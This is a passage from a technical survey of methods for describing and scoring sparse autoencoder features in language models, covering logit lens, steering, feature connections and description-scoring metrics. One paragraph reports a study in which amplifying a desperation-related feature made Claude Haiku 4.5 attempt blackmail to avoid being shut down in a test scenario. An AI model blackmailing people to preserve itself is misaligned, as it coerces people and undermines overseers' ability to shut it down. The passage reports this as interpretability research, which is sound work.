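where LN is the model's final normalization. Suppose that $d_i$ is (0.6, 0.8) and that the rows for "green", "red" and "the" are (0.5, 1), (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0). Leaving out the normalization, the scores are 1.1, 0.2 and −0.6, so the feature promotes "green" and suppresses "the". Researchers usually read the 10 to 50 tokens with the highest scores.

This list covers only the direct path from the feature to the output. The layers in between also take the feature as input, and they can add to its effect or cancel it. The logit lens gave almost only green words for both of Goel and colleagues' features, so it could not distinguish them either.

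In early layers, the list may show the tokens that activate a feature instead of the tokens it promotes. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) took 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models and measured how many of each feature's most strongly activating tokens were also among its top 20 logit-lens tokens. The overlap was high in the first half of the model and close to zero in the last third. For example, one feature in layer 8 activates on the word "primary", and its top logit-lens tokens are spellings of "primary".

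Gemma's architecture probably contributes to this. It uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a direction that matches a token's embedding also matches its unembedding. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, a weight-based account first posted in January 2026, compares Gemma 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate matrices. It counts a feature's token list as coherent if the top ten tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and the scores are concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of Gemma's features met these criteria, with the most in early and late layers. In Llama, almost none did in the early layers, but over half did in the last.

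Projecting Llama's encoder vectors onto the embedding matrix gave the reverse pattern, with many coherent lists of tokens in the early layers and almost none after the first third of the model. A researcher can therefore get a first description of Llama's early features from the encoder, and of its late features from the decoder, with little compute. In Gemma, a coherent list from an early layer could describe either the input or the output.

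### Steering and ablation

An intervention measures the effect that the logit lens only predicts. Ablation removes a feature from the residual stream $h$, and steering adds some amount $\alpha$ of it:

$$h_{\text{ablated}} = h - f_i\,d_i \qquad\qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha\,d_i$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's activation. The later layers then run as usual on the changed vector. Ablation tests whether a feature matters on a text where it is active, though a null result may only mean that other features do the same job. Steering works on any text, but it shows what a direction can make the model do, which may differ from what it normally does.

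Measuring the effect of editing a feature requires the right baseline, because passing activations through an SAE changes the output even when no feature is edited. When Paulo and colleagues ablate a feature, they add the reconstruction error back. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) instead compares the edited reconstruction with an unedited one.

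Arad and colleagues steered with the "primary" feature while the model continued the words "She saw a". At high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". By contrast, moderate steering with a layer 22 feature whose logit-lens tokens are forms of "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. The model repeated the word "hair" only at high strength.

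Their output score detects this difference with a single steered forward pass on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". Among the feature's top 20 logit-lens tokens, it takes the one that the model ranks highest, with probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p \qquad\qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

The "hair" feature scored 0.81 and the "primary" feature 0.000005. High input and output scores rarely occurred in the same feature.

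The output score is useful for choosing features to steer with, but the reported gain is partly due to other changes. Arad and colleagues say that filtering out features with low output scores improves SAE steering two- to threefold on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. That figure compares their results with AxBench's published ones. Their own runs without the filter were already better:

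| Gemma 2 9B | AxBench's SAE result | Arad and colleagues, no filter | Arad and colleagues, strictest filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| Layer 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

The filter itself improved the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several steering methods and tasks, that the features whose activations best track a behavior are often not the best ones for steering it.

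Attribution methods are meant to estimate a feature's influence without intervening on it, often from gradients. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared three such methods on 116 features of GPT-2, using film reviews. The methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but their correlation with the measured size of steering effects was at most 0.28. This mismatch may partly reflect the setup, since the methods explained a separate sentiment classifier, while the interventions measured the model's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful". Even so, agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that they are right about the model.

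### Comparing interventions at equal strength

Some directions have to be added in larger amounts than others to change the model's output. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B with 100 features related to refusal. For each feature, they looked for the smallest coefficient $\alpha$ that raised the model's refusal rate on a set of safety-related prompts by 10 percentage points. It was between 2 and 10 for 88 features, and the other 12 didn't produce that increase even at 20. Features with close neighbors in the dictionary tended to need a smaller coefficient. Khan and colleagues suggest that steering along one direction also steers the model along nearby ones, in which case part of the effect comes from the neighbors.

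Strength matters for descriptions because any direction has an obvious effect if it is strong enough. A model that repeats one word forever is easy to describe, but this says little about the feature. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount. They measure the strength of an intervention $I$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without it, averaged over prompts $x$:

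$$\sigma(I) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_I(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

If a model normally gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and steering changes these to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. It is zero when steering changes nothing. For each feature, a search adjusts the coefficient until the divergence is within about 10% of a chosen target.

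The rest of their procedure produces a description of the effect and grades it. They collect 40 texts on which the feature is active and cut each one off at the first token that activates it. For ten of these, the explainer sees the tokens whose probability steering raises most, and it writes a short description such as "numbers". On the other 30, the model writes up to eight tokens with steering and up to eight without. A scorer model then reads each passage followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and the procedure records how probable the scorer finds the description as the next words. The intervention score is

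$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log p(z \mid t_I) - \log p(z \mid t)\right]$$

where $z$ is the description, $t_I$ is the text with steering and $t$ is the text without. If the description has a probability of 0.02 after the steered text and 0.005 after the normal one, that prompt contributes ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, real features with their own descriptions scored higher than both features of an untrained SAE and real features with shuffled descriptions. Scores were highest in late layers, probably because less computation remains between the feature and the output. Because the model generates at most eight new tokens, the test also favors features that affect the next few words over features that shape a whole answer.

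Intervention scores in layer 32 had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, which grade descriptions of inputs. So features that are hard to describe by their activating texts are, on average, a little easier to describe by their effects. The relation is too weak to identify individual output features from low fuzzing scores, and it nearly disappears in the early layers and in layer 41, the last. (The estimate that about 15% of features are output features comes up in "How far the scores can be trusted".)

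### Following a feature's connections

Most of a middle-layer feature's effect passes through later features, so what they stand for is also evidence about it. The direct connection from feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ is the product of one's decoder direction and the other's encoder vector:

$$V_{ij} = w_j \cdot d_i$$

This virtual weight is the amount that one unit of feature $i$ adds to the input of feature $j$. Computing it requires no text, but a large value may never matter in practice. Because of superposition, unrelated features can have large weights between them by accident. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives an example from a one-layer model, where the largest weight from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

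TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution) reduces this problem by combining each virtual weight with statistics on how the two features activate together. It removes a large weight from the ranking if the two features are never active on the same token, and moves a moderate weight up if they often are. TWERA therefore needs activations from a corpus as well as the weights.

Goel and colleagues used TWERA to list the later features that each green feature affects most. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers. Feature A connected to features for hex color codes, such as one that predicts the next digits of a code. Feature B connected to features for color names in several languages, including one that makes the model output "green".

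If feature A represents green as a hex code, suppressing it should affect answers to questions about hex codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. Suppressing it had no effect on the question about grass, so an ablation on that prompt alone would have missed the feature's effect on the output.

A broader test of the method used ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when it was suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one, with different evidence each time. The normalized rank is 0 if the right feature always comes first and 1 if it always comes last, so random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

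| Evidence about each feature | Normalized rank |
|---|---|
| Activating examples | 0.457 |
| Activating examples and logit-lens tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating examples and TWERA's later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, this moves the right feature from an average position of 2.8 to 2.4, compared with 3 for guessing. Activating examples alone were hardly better than guessing, though the researchers had picked groups in which the examples looked alike. The later features helped more than the logit lens, but the improvement is modest, and ten groups are too few to measure its size well.

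The distinction can matter for safety. Goel and colleagues studied several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a test in which the model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally recognizes the test and refuses to take part. Only one feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it. When the researchers amplified each of these features, only that one made the model attempt blackmail.

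Weighting by joint activity can understate inhibition. If one feature reliably keeps another inactive, the two are rarely active together, so TWERA gives their connection little weight even if it is important. Virtual weights also leave out effects that pass through attention. An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector at each position, and each position draws information from the earlier positions whose keys best match its query.

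*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* estimates a feature's part in this by projecting its decoder direction through the query and key matrices of the next layer. For features $i$ and $j$ and a head whose vectors have $d_h$ dimensions, the match is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where $q_i$ is the query that feature $i$ produces and $k_j$ the key that feature $j$ produces. A feature whose query strongly favors a few keys should affect where the head attends. Ablation confirmed this. Removing such a feature changed the head's attention by a median of at least 43 times as much as removing a comparable feature from the same position. In Gemma 2, these attention scores peak in the middle layers, where coherent token lists are rarest. The scores only show that a feature directs attention, however, and someone still has to work out what information the head moves.

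### Writing descriptions from outputs

An explainer can be given this output evidence just as it is given activating texts. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) tested two ways of doing this. VocabProj gives the explainer the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens from the logit lens. TokenChange amplifies the feature on 32 short random prompts and gives the explainer the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most. Neither method requires searching for activating texts.

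They compared these descriptions with ordinary ones, written from the strongest activating examples, on two tests:

- **Input test:** a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the average activation is higher on the first five, which is a lenient standard.
- **Output test:** a judge model sees three sets of texts, one from steering with the feature and two from steering with random others, all at matched KL divergences. The description passes if the judge uses it to pick the right set, which guessing would do a third of the time.

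Ordinary descriptions did better on the input test, and output-based descriptions did better on the output test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the evidence usually did best on both tests. For Gemma 2, the combinations beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points. Giving the explainer all the raw evidence at once generally worked better on the input test, while joining the finished descriptions worked better on the output test.

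Understanding some features requires combining what activates them with what they promote. One feature activates on text about business competition and promotes words about war, which together suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output descriptions of 100 features by hand, considering only descriptions that passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description, for another 23 the two complemented each other, and for 13 they had no clear relation.

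Output descriptions can also help find activating texts for features that seem dead. The researchers took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B for which Neuronpedia had no activations and wrote prompts based on their VocabProj and TokenChange results. These prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream, but only 9% of those from feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start-of-text marker and a single token, so the result doesn't show that the features activate on ordinary text.

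Both methods describe a feature using words from the vocabulary, so they work poorly for some features, such as those that track a token's position. They would also have trouble with the attention features in Gemma's middle layers.

### Different directions with the same effect

Very different directions can have the same effect on a model's output, so a shared effect doesn't show that two directions represent the same feature. Jacob G-W (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, started with a vector that makes Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small open model from Alibaba, answer in Python code when added at layer 8. G-W then trained a second vector, perpendicular to the first, to produce the same activations at layer 16, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on. More than 800 of these vectors made the model write code, mostly in Python, in a space with only 2,048 dimensions.

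G-W proposed two explanations without fully believing either. The model might store many copies of a common concept such as code, so that it can use whichever copy interferes least with everything else. Or the vectors might be artificial inputs that the model never produces on its own. The vectors' lengths favor the second explanation, because the original has a length of 7, while the new ones have lengths of around 20 and stop producing code when scaled down to 7.

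The vectors might also all overlap slightly with a single code direction. The squared cosines between a fixed direction and any set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so 800 such vectors could each have a cosine of about 0.035 with the code direction. A vector of length 20 would then have a component of 0.7 along it, as much as the original vector would have with a cosine of 0.1. Nobody has confirmed that such a direction exists, but small overlaps could be enough.

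G-W found that averaging 20 of the vectors produced no code. This is weak evidence against a common direction, because the average of 20 perpendicular vectors of length 20 has a length of only 20/√20 ≈ 4.5, and the individual vectors already fail at length 7. Summing the vectors would have been a fairer test.

The result means that two directions that both make a model write code may still need separate descriptions. It also means that a steering effect alone doesn't show that the model itself uses the direction to produce that effect. G-W suggested checking this directly by having the model write code without steering and seeing whether any of the 800 vectors are strongly present in its activations. The equivalent for an SAE feature is to ablate it on texts where it is naturally active and see whether the effect found by steering disappears.

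## Scoring a description

A description of what activates a feature also predicts how the feature will behave on new texts. Researchers grade it by giving it to a second language model, the scorer, and comparing the scorer's predictions with the feature's real activity. (Intervention scoring, which grades descriptions of a feature's effect, came up in "Finding out what a direction does to the model's output".)

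A description that is too narrow has low recall, which is the share of activating texts that it picks out. One that is too broad has low precision, which is the share of the texts it picks out that really activate the feature. One common way to combine them is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the earlier counts give:

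| Description | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 60/60 = 1 | 60/100 = 0.6 | 0.75 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 40/60 = 0.67 | 40/40 = 1 | 0.8 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A score must measure precision to distinguish the correct description from the broad one, and recall to distinguish it from the narrow one. Most scores in use measure one of the two much better than the other.

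### Simulation

In simulation, the method OpenAI used for GPT-2's neurons, the scorer predicts how active the feature is on each token, often on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $s_t$ and the real ones $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{a}$ are the averages. A perfect prediction gives 1, and guessing gives about 0.

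Simulation is a hard task for the scorer, so a low score doesn't always mean the description is bad. Paulo and colleagues' pipeline described one feature as responding to URLs with query parameters. The description scored 0.97 on fuzzing, an easier test of the same kind, but only 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer had to guess which parts of each URL were active.

Simulation also takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on a small sample in which about half the texts are the feature's strongest examples and the rest are random. As a result, the score does little to penalize descriptions that are too broad. A scorer given only the description "stop" will predict activity on every "stop", but the sample will contain hardly any texts where that prediction is wrong. EleutherAI therefore describes simulation as biased toward recall.

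### Detection and fuzzing

SAE features are inactive on almost all tokens, so most of the variation in a feature's activity is simply whether it is active at all. Detection and fuzzing test only that. In detection, the scorer reads the description and five short texts, and answers yes or no for each text. Delphi's tests use 100 activating texts from across the activation range and 100 random texts on which the feature is inactive. The score is the accuracy:

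$$S = \frac{\text{activating texts accepted} + \text{inactive texts rejected}}{\text{all texts}}$$

Some researchers instead report the AUC, the probability that a random activating text gets a higher rating than a random inactive one. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

Fuzzing tests whether the description identifies the right tokens, which detection doesn't do because its scorer judges only whole texts. In fuzzing, the scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are correct. The marks are on the active tokens in some texts and on randomly chosen inactive tokens in others. The score is again the scorer's accuracy.

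The two scores can diverge when a description names the right token but the wrong context. Suppose a feature is active on "is" when it introduces a definition, as in "A lease is a contract that". The explainer happened to see mostly textbooks and wrote "the word *is* in formal writing", but the feature is just as active on definitions in children's books and chat messages. The scorer might then give these invented but realistic answers:

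| Test | Accepts, correctly | Accepts, wrongly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 48 of 100 activating texts | 20 of 100 random texts | (48 + 80)/200 = 0.64 |
| Fuzzing | 88 of 100 correct markings | 6 of 100 wrong markings | (88 + 94)/200 = 0.91 |

In detection, the scorer rejects the informal definitions and accepts formal texts that happen to contain "is". In fuzzing, the wrong marks fall on words like "the" and "contract", so recognizing "is" is almost enough to tell right marks from wrong ones. With the description "the word *is* introducing a definition", the detection score might rise to 0.93, while the fuzzing score could rise only a little.

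Paulo and colleagues found a similar real case. They described a feature that is active on phrases like "is needed" as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The description scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing.

Comparing the two scores works here because "is" is a common word. If the description were just "stop", the scorer would accept nearly all the activating texts and reject nearly all the random ones, since few of them contain "stop". The detection and fuzzing scores would both be high even though the description leaves out the context.

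Checking errors on correct and wrong markings separately is also useful. EleutherAI's first version of fuzzing used 50 correct markings and 20 wrong ones per feature, and the scorer recognized almost none of the wrong ones. A scorer that accepted every marking would have had a raw accuracy of 71%. EleutherAI avoided this inflated score by reporting balanced accuracy, which weights the two groups equally.

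### Surprisal and embedding similarity

Surprisal scoring measures how much a description helps a language model predict the text itself. For a text $x$ and a description $z$, the benefit is

$$v(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0)$$

where $z_0$ is the uninformative description "Various unrelated sentences". If a text has a log-probability of −80 after $z_0$ and −74 after $z$, the benefit is 6. A good description should help more on activating texts than on inactive ones, so the score is the AUC of $v$.

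Embedding scoring uses a small model to convert the description and the test texts into vectors. It ranks the texts by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the description's, and the score is the AUC of that ranking. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters and found that one with 7 billion did not improve the scores significantly.

Embedding similarity is better suited to features that track a topic than to features that track a particular word. The description of one feature, which is active on "plus", mentions logical operators and conjunctions. This description scored 0.73 on simulation but only 0.43 on embedding similarity, because a sentence about installation costs "plus" construction costs is not about conjunctions. Another description mentions words for movement and progression. It scored 0.74 on embedding similarity, since most of the activating texts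 mention motion, but 0.04 on simulation, where the scorer picked the wrong words.

### Costs and agreement with people

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring each description on 100 texts, and compared the scores with human ratings:

| Method | Cost per 100,000 features, Llama 70B | Cost per 100,000 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 | 0.69 |
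| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 | 0.60 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 | – |
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | – | – | 0.34 |
| Embedding similarity | $50, with a small embedding model | – | 0.32 |

The cheaper form of simulation needs the scorer's probabilities for tokens in the prompt, which the providers of the strongest closed models don't offer. Even detection costs about 30 times what Paulo and colleagues estimate for writing the descriptions. Running both detection and fuzzing on a dictionary of 262,144 features would cost about $3,300 with Llama, or twice that with the 200 texts that Delphi's tests use. Reusing the repeated part of the prompt could lower these costs.

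For the human comparison, people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted 700 texts in total, with at least five texts per feature. The four options ranged from a description unrelated to the text to one that "describes the activation of the tokens". The researchers averaged each feature's ratings and used Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, to compare these averages with each automated score.

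With only 81 descriptions, the differences between fuzzing, simulation and detection could easily be due to chance, but the gap between these three and the other two methods, surprisal and embedding similarity, is probably real. The top option on the rating scale mentions tokens, which may favor fuzzing and simulation. Raters also had no option for marking a description as too broad. Someone who saw "stop" marked in every text could reasonably give the description "stop" the top rating each time. The correlations are therefore better evidence that a score reflects recall than that it reflects precision.

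The scores also partly measure different things. On 800 descriptions, fuzzing had a correlation of 0.75 with simulation and 0.73 with detection, and surprisal had one of 0.79 with embedding similarity. But simulation and surprisal had a correlation of only 0.15. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score, with embedding similarity as a cheap first check. (How much each score changes with the sample of texts is a separate problem, covered in "How far the scores can be trusted".)

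### The base-rate problem

Detection uses equal numbers of activating and inactive texts, but in real text, activating examples are very rare. Suppose a scorer using some description accepts 90% of activating texts and wrongly accepts 10% of the others. On a balanced test, its accuracy is 90%. If one text in 10,000 activates the feature, a million texts would give:

| | Number of texts | Accepted |
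|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 100 | 90 |
| Feature inactive | 999,900 | 99,990 |

Only 90 of the 100,080 accepted texts, or about 0.09%, activate the feature. In general, if a share $p$ of texts activates the feature, and the scorer accepts a share $r$ of these and a share $f$ of the others,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

Precision reaches 50% in this example only if the scorer wrongly accepts no more than about one inactive text in 11,000. A test with 100 inactive texts is too small to measure a rate that low. Even if the scorer rejects all 100, the true rate of wrong acceptances could plausibly be as high as 3%, which would mean a precision of 0.3%. Some of the wrong acceptances may also be due to the scorer's mistakes rather than a fault in the description.

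Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked whether 18 common metrics can detect this kind of error. They used units in vision and language models, with labels marking the inputs that contain each unit's matching concept. They added labels to random inputs until the number of labels had doubled, to imitate a description that is too broad, and removed half the labels to imitate one that is too narrow. A metric passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in both tests.

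Recall, balanced accuracy, correlation on a mix of top and random examples, and AUC all failed the test with extra labels. F1, correlation on a uniform sample, and the area under the precision–recall curve passed both tests. The failures were worst for rare concepts. If we broaden a perfect description of our one-in-10,000 feature to cover twice as many examples, its F1 falls from 1 to 0.67, but its balanced accuracy falls only to 0.99995.

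However, using a better metric on a uniform sample is too expensive for rare features. Finding 100 texts that activate this feature would require sampling about a million. Scoring all of the sampled texts would cost about $59 for a single description at the Llama price for detection.

Small balanced tests are still in use. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which studies features active on whole passages, scores each description on four active and four inactive passages. Such a test can show that a description is better than no description, but it gives very little information about the description's precision.

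### Purity

Purity reverses the roles by treating the feature's activation as a detector of the described concept. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, have a language model rate natural texts as 0 (concept absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). They discard the texts rated 1 and rank the rest by activation. The score is the average precision:

$$AP = \sum_j (R_j - R_{j-1})\,P_j$$

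where $P_j$ is the share of the top $j$ texts that express the concept, and $R_j$ is the share of all concept texts found among them. For example, if the three texts in the ranking have ratings of 2, 0 and 2, the score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83. The text in second place lowers the score because it activates the feature strongly without expressing the concept.

Purity is therefore good at detecting a second meaning that the description leaves out. On neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, Puri and colleagues found many descriptions with high simulation scores and low purity. The top tenth of descriptions by simulation score had slightly worse purity than the full sample.

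But purity can be high for a description that is too broad if few of the rated texts express the concept without activating the feature. One feature is active on the idiom "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Its purity was high, presumably because the sample contained few texts about ordinary belts.

### Choosing negative examples

A small test can still detect a broad description if the inactive texts resemble the activating ones. Suppose the scorer has the description "stop" and accepts 97 of 100 activating texts. The result then depends almost entirely on the inactive texts:

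| Inactive texts | Wrongly accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 of 100 | 0.98 |
| Contain "stop", feature inactive | 97 of 100 | 0.50 |

Negative examples that contain the same token as the activating texts are a good choice when the context might matter. For descriptions of a topic, texts that match the description but don't activate the feature are more useful. EleutherAI also suggested making negative examples from activating texts, either by replacing the active token with a synonym that doesn't activate the feature or by rewriting the surrounding words.

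Negatives can also come from the feature's neighbors in the dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each description on up to 50 random texts where the feature is inactive and, separately, on up to 50 texts where it is inactive but a feature with a similar decoder direction is active. Similar features are often active together, so it is important to check that the original feature is inactive on these texts. EleutherAI's early experiments with neighbors didn't fully account for this.

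Neighbors also help when several features fit the same description, a problem that ordinary detection can't reveal. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that researchers had described by hand and found that 101 were described as "plural nouns". Each could score well on detection, though the description doesn't distinguish it from the other 100.

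McCann proposes a discrimination score for this. For a feature $f$, it takes the $k$ features that are most often active on the same texts, and computes

$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} P\big(J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big)$$

where $t^+$ is a text that activates $f$ but not the neighbor $g$, $t^-$ is a text that activates $g$ but not $f$, and $J$ is how likely the scorer thinks it is that the text activates $f$. A description that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5.

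McCann has not yet tested the score. With eight neighbors and four pairs of texts for each, McCann estimates that it costs about 32 times as much as detection. That seems too high, because the 32 pairs contain 64 texts, fewer than the 100 in Paulo and colleagues' cost estimate for detection. The cost could be similar if the scorer judges several texts per prompt.

A test on difficult negatives deliberately overrepresents hard cases, so accuracy on it does not estimate accuracy on ordinary text. It makes sense to report results on difficult and random negatives side by side rather than combine them.

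### Writing new texts from the description

Generation tests, such as the generative accuracy used for SAGE and SAEExplainer, have a language model write new texts from the description, which avoids the search for negative examples. He et al. ask the model for varied, natural sentences of 15 to 30 words. The simplest score is the share of generated texts that activate the feature.

Puri and colleagues call their version clarity. It compares the new texts with random natural ones:

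$$G = |2P - 1|$$

where $P$ is the probability that a new text activates the feature more strongly than a random one. If this happens in 90% of comparisons, clarity is 0.8. Ties should count as half, since an SAE feature is inactive on most random texts. The absolute value is there for neurons that represent a concept with negative activations.

Clarity detected the error in the "belt" description because texts written from it did not reliably activate the feature. Generation tests measure precision better than recall. If the description is "stop after *don't*", every text written from it may activate the feature, but the test won't show that "won't stop" does too. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that these tests favor narrow descriptions and shouldn't be used alone.

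A broad description can also pass by luck. If the description is just "stop", the writer may happen to produce mostly sentences with "don't stop". Asking for varied contexts reduces this risk but can't rule it out.

### Feature sensitivity

When a text written from a description fails to activate the feature, either the description or the feature could be at fault. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, remove the description from the test. They collect 15 activating examples, and GPT-4.1 mini writes ten new texts that resemble them. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate the feature:

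$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{new texts on which the feature is active}}{\text{new texts}}$$

This reveals features that are inactive on texts similar to their own examples. Detection can't find this problem because its positive examples are all texts that activate the feature, and its random negatives rarely contain the concept. A feature described as "harmful requests" could have a high detection score and still be inactive on half of all harmful requests. Generation tests would show that something is wrong, but not whether to rewrite the description or distrust the feature.

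Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. They kept the 2,061 that were active often enough and still activated on at least 90% of their examples when the examples were shortened. Of these, 1,347 had descriptions with automated scores of at least 0.9. Even among these, 82 features (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less. The first filter had removed rare features and those that need a long context, so the rates for the full dictionary could be quite different.

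The new texts might be poor imitations, so the researchers had people compare them with the original examples without knowing which texts were new. They rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as "indistinguishable" from its examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. This suggests that most of the failures come from the features. A feature could still depend on a detail that neither the people nor GPT-4.1 mini noticed, in which case it would be narrower than its examples suggest rather than unreliable.

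Sensitivity doesn't measure whether a description is correct, and a feature that was active on every text would get a perfect score. The test can also miss a kind of text that fits the description but doesn't activate the feature, if none of the ten new texts is of that kind. For example, a mathematics feature may be inactive on algebra because a narrower algebra feature is active there instead. Researchers call this feature absorption. If the 15 examples contain no algebra, the new texts may not contain any either.

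Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those of about a million. Puri and colleagues found that the clarity of Neuronpedia's descriptions fell from 0.43 to 0.29 between dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features. They suspect narrower concepts are harder to describe. Tian and colleagues' results suggest that some of the decline in clarity could come from the features themselves, though nobody seems to have taken both measures on the same dictionaries.

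## How far the scores can be trusted

A single score can mislead, because the same description can get very different scores when only the sample of texts changes. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues had a language model describe one feature five times, each time from a new random sample of its activating texts. Three of the descriptions read "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but their simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01.

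### How much the pipeline affects a score

To find out how common this is, van der Ben and colleagues used SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. They tested simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity on 159 to 267 features at a time, and changed one part of the pipeline while holding the rest fixed. They summarized the results with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

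$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single feature's score from one condition to the next. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. Researchers usually consider that good and values below 0.5 poor. An estimate can be slightly negative when the scores show no consistency. In the table, the first number is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

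| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code) | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw (five random sets of ten strongly activating texts) | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini) | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
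| Paraphrase (the original and three rewordings) | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description hardly affects its simulation and detection scores. But when the corpus or the draw changes, none of the four scores reaches an ICC of 0.5. A feature's score can reasonably differ between corpora (see "Grouping the samples by domain"), though consistency was poor even between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. A different draw shouldn't change the scores at all. Comparing the descriptions doesn't reveal this problem, since descriptions from different draws were usually very similar.

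Some of this instability probably comes from small tests. Each detection score used ten activating and ten random texts, so one changed answer moved it by 0.05. The standard deviation between features on a single draw was only 0.05 to 0.06, so two features' scores often differed by a single answer. Delphi's tests use 200 texts and should be more stable, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

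The fuzzing results are weak evidence about fuzzing in general. Average scores were only 0.51 to 0.57, barely better than guessing, while a similar test by Paulo and colleagues gave about 0.76. Fuzzing measured almost nothing in this setup, so its scores were very unlikely to be consistent.

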